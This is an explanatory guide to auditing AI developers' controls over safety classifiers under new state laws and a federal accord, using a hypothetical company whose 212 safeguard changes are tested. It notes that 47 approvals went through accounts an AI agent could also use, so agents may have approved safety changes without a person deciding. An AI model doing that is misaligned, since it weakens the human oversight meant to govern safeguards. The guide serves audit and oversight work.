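For a developer that the law covers, the audit concerns its framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as expert-level help with a chemical weapon. The developer must comply with its own framework, so if the developer promises in it that two people will approve every change to the chemistry classifier, the auditor can test whether they did.

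The Act gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. If the developer's framework promises that safety configuration changes will be approved, the approval records, deployment logs and rule history seem clearly necessary. If the framework mentions only "appropriate safeguards", the developer can more easily argue that they aren't. The auditor can reply that the Act also requires a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, but a regulator or court may eventually have to decide what that requirement covers.

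The developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and may require the auditor to work on its premises. These limits protect trade secrets, but they could leave the auditor unable to support a finding later. Before starting, the auditor should get permission to run a script on site and to keep its results, the queries and the hashes of the exports. The audit report must describe the method and the kind of information reviewed, and that description is the natural place to mention any restriction that affected the work.

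The developer must publish a summary of the findings and an appropriately redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

California's AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and, from 1 January 2029, allows only registered auditors to assess the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law (enacted text in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). CIO Dive reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026 along with SB 813, which sets out how third-party organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law.

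AB 1405 requires an auditor's report to describe any matters within its scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access. It doesn't require any company to undergo an audit or open its records, but if Ana's company refused to hand over its console logs, the report would have to disclose that material gap. Auditors must also keep the documents that support their results for at least 10 years.

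The law also bars auditors from evaluating their own work, so a firm that designed Ana's approval system couldn't later audit it. Licensed accountants can meet the reporting and independence rules by following their professional standards, if their reports cover the subjects the law requires.

President Donald Trump and six AI companies signed the White House accord in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. After the November elections, CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* still described it as nonbinding.

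Each company agreed to have an external auditor or evaluator assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a single method of testing. A company could therefore ask an evaluator to send dangerous questions to its chatbot and count the refusals, without showing who had changed the filters. That would test the filters on the day of the evaluation, but not whether two-person control was in place during the year. An auditor who takes on this work should require access to the configuration history in the contract.

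Congress could still change the state rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that one section of a pending federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas, including third-party auditing. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, called in November for a version that would let more protective state laws stand. A developer preparing for its first Illinois audit in 2028 should watch this bill, but it can start keeping the records now, because GitHub won't keep all of them until then.

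### Wording the conclusion

Suppose the auditor of Ana's company has tested all 212 safeguard changes and sorted them as follows:

| Result | Changes |
|---|---|
| Approved before taking effect, with credentials that only the approver could use | 140 |
| Approved before taking effect, through an account that an AI agent could also use | 47 |
| Approved only after taking effect | 5 |
| Approved, but the records don't show whether this came first | 11 |
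| No approval found | 9 |

The company might prefer to report that 100% of its pull requests were approved, or add the first two rows and report that 88% of safeguard changes were approved in advance through accounts. Both figures are accurate, but there is evidence that a second person gave prior approval for only 140 changes, or 66%. The true number may be higher, because people may have made some or all of the 47 decisions that went through shared accounts.

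The auditor's conclusion could read:

> In 2026, 212 changes to safeguard configuration took effect on the public service. For 187 of them, an authorised account other than the author's approved the exact setting beforehand. For 47 of these, an AI agent could also use the approving account, and the records do not show whether a person or an agent made the decision. Five changes received approval only after they took effect, three of them under the emergency procedure. For another 11, the records do not show whether approval came first. The auditor found no approval for the remaining nine, which staff made outside the pull request process. The approval rule therefore did not work consistently throughout the year.

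The report should give a separate conclusion on design. The six console edits show that the rule didn't stop staff from changing safeguards outside GitHub, which would be a design fault even if Ben had agreed to every edit by phone.

The report should also describe the effect of each exception. Raising the blocking threshold through the console may break the same rule as lowering it, but raising it lets more harmful messages through. For each change that loosened a safeguard without prior approval, the report should state how long the change was live before someone approved or reversed it.

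Some common findings need careful wording:

| Evidence | Wording it supports | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample of 25 from 1,000 changes has no exceptions | "The auditor tested 25 changes and found no exceptions." | "All changes had approval." |
| The history of the rules starts in July | "The auditor could not establish whether the rule was in force before July." | "The rule was in force all year." |
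| A search finds no approval | "The auditor found no approval in the systems listed below." | "Nobody approved the change." |
| An agent submitted an approval through Ben's account | "Ben's account approved the change. The records do not show who decided." | "Ben approved the change", or "No person approved the change." |

Manji proposes that a company disclose agent-submitted approvals in the system description it gives a SOC 2 auditor, and keep a record that a person with authority owned each decision. Bashi AI plans to make the disclosure, but no auditor has yet assessed whether disclosure would be enough.

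Disclosure can't repair the evidence for past changes. If Ben now signs a statement that he made all 47 decisions, the auditor can report that he said so. The finding should stay the same unless a record made at the time of the changes supports his statement.
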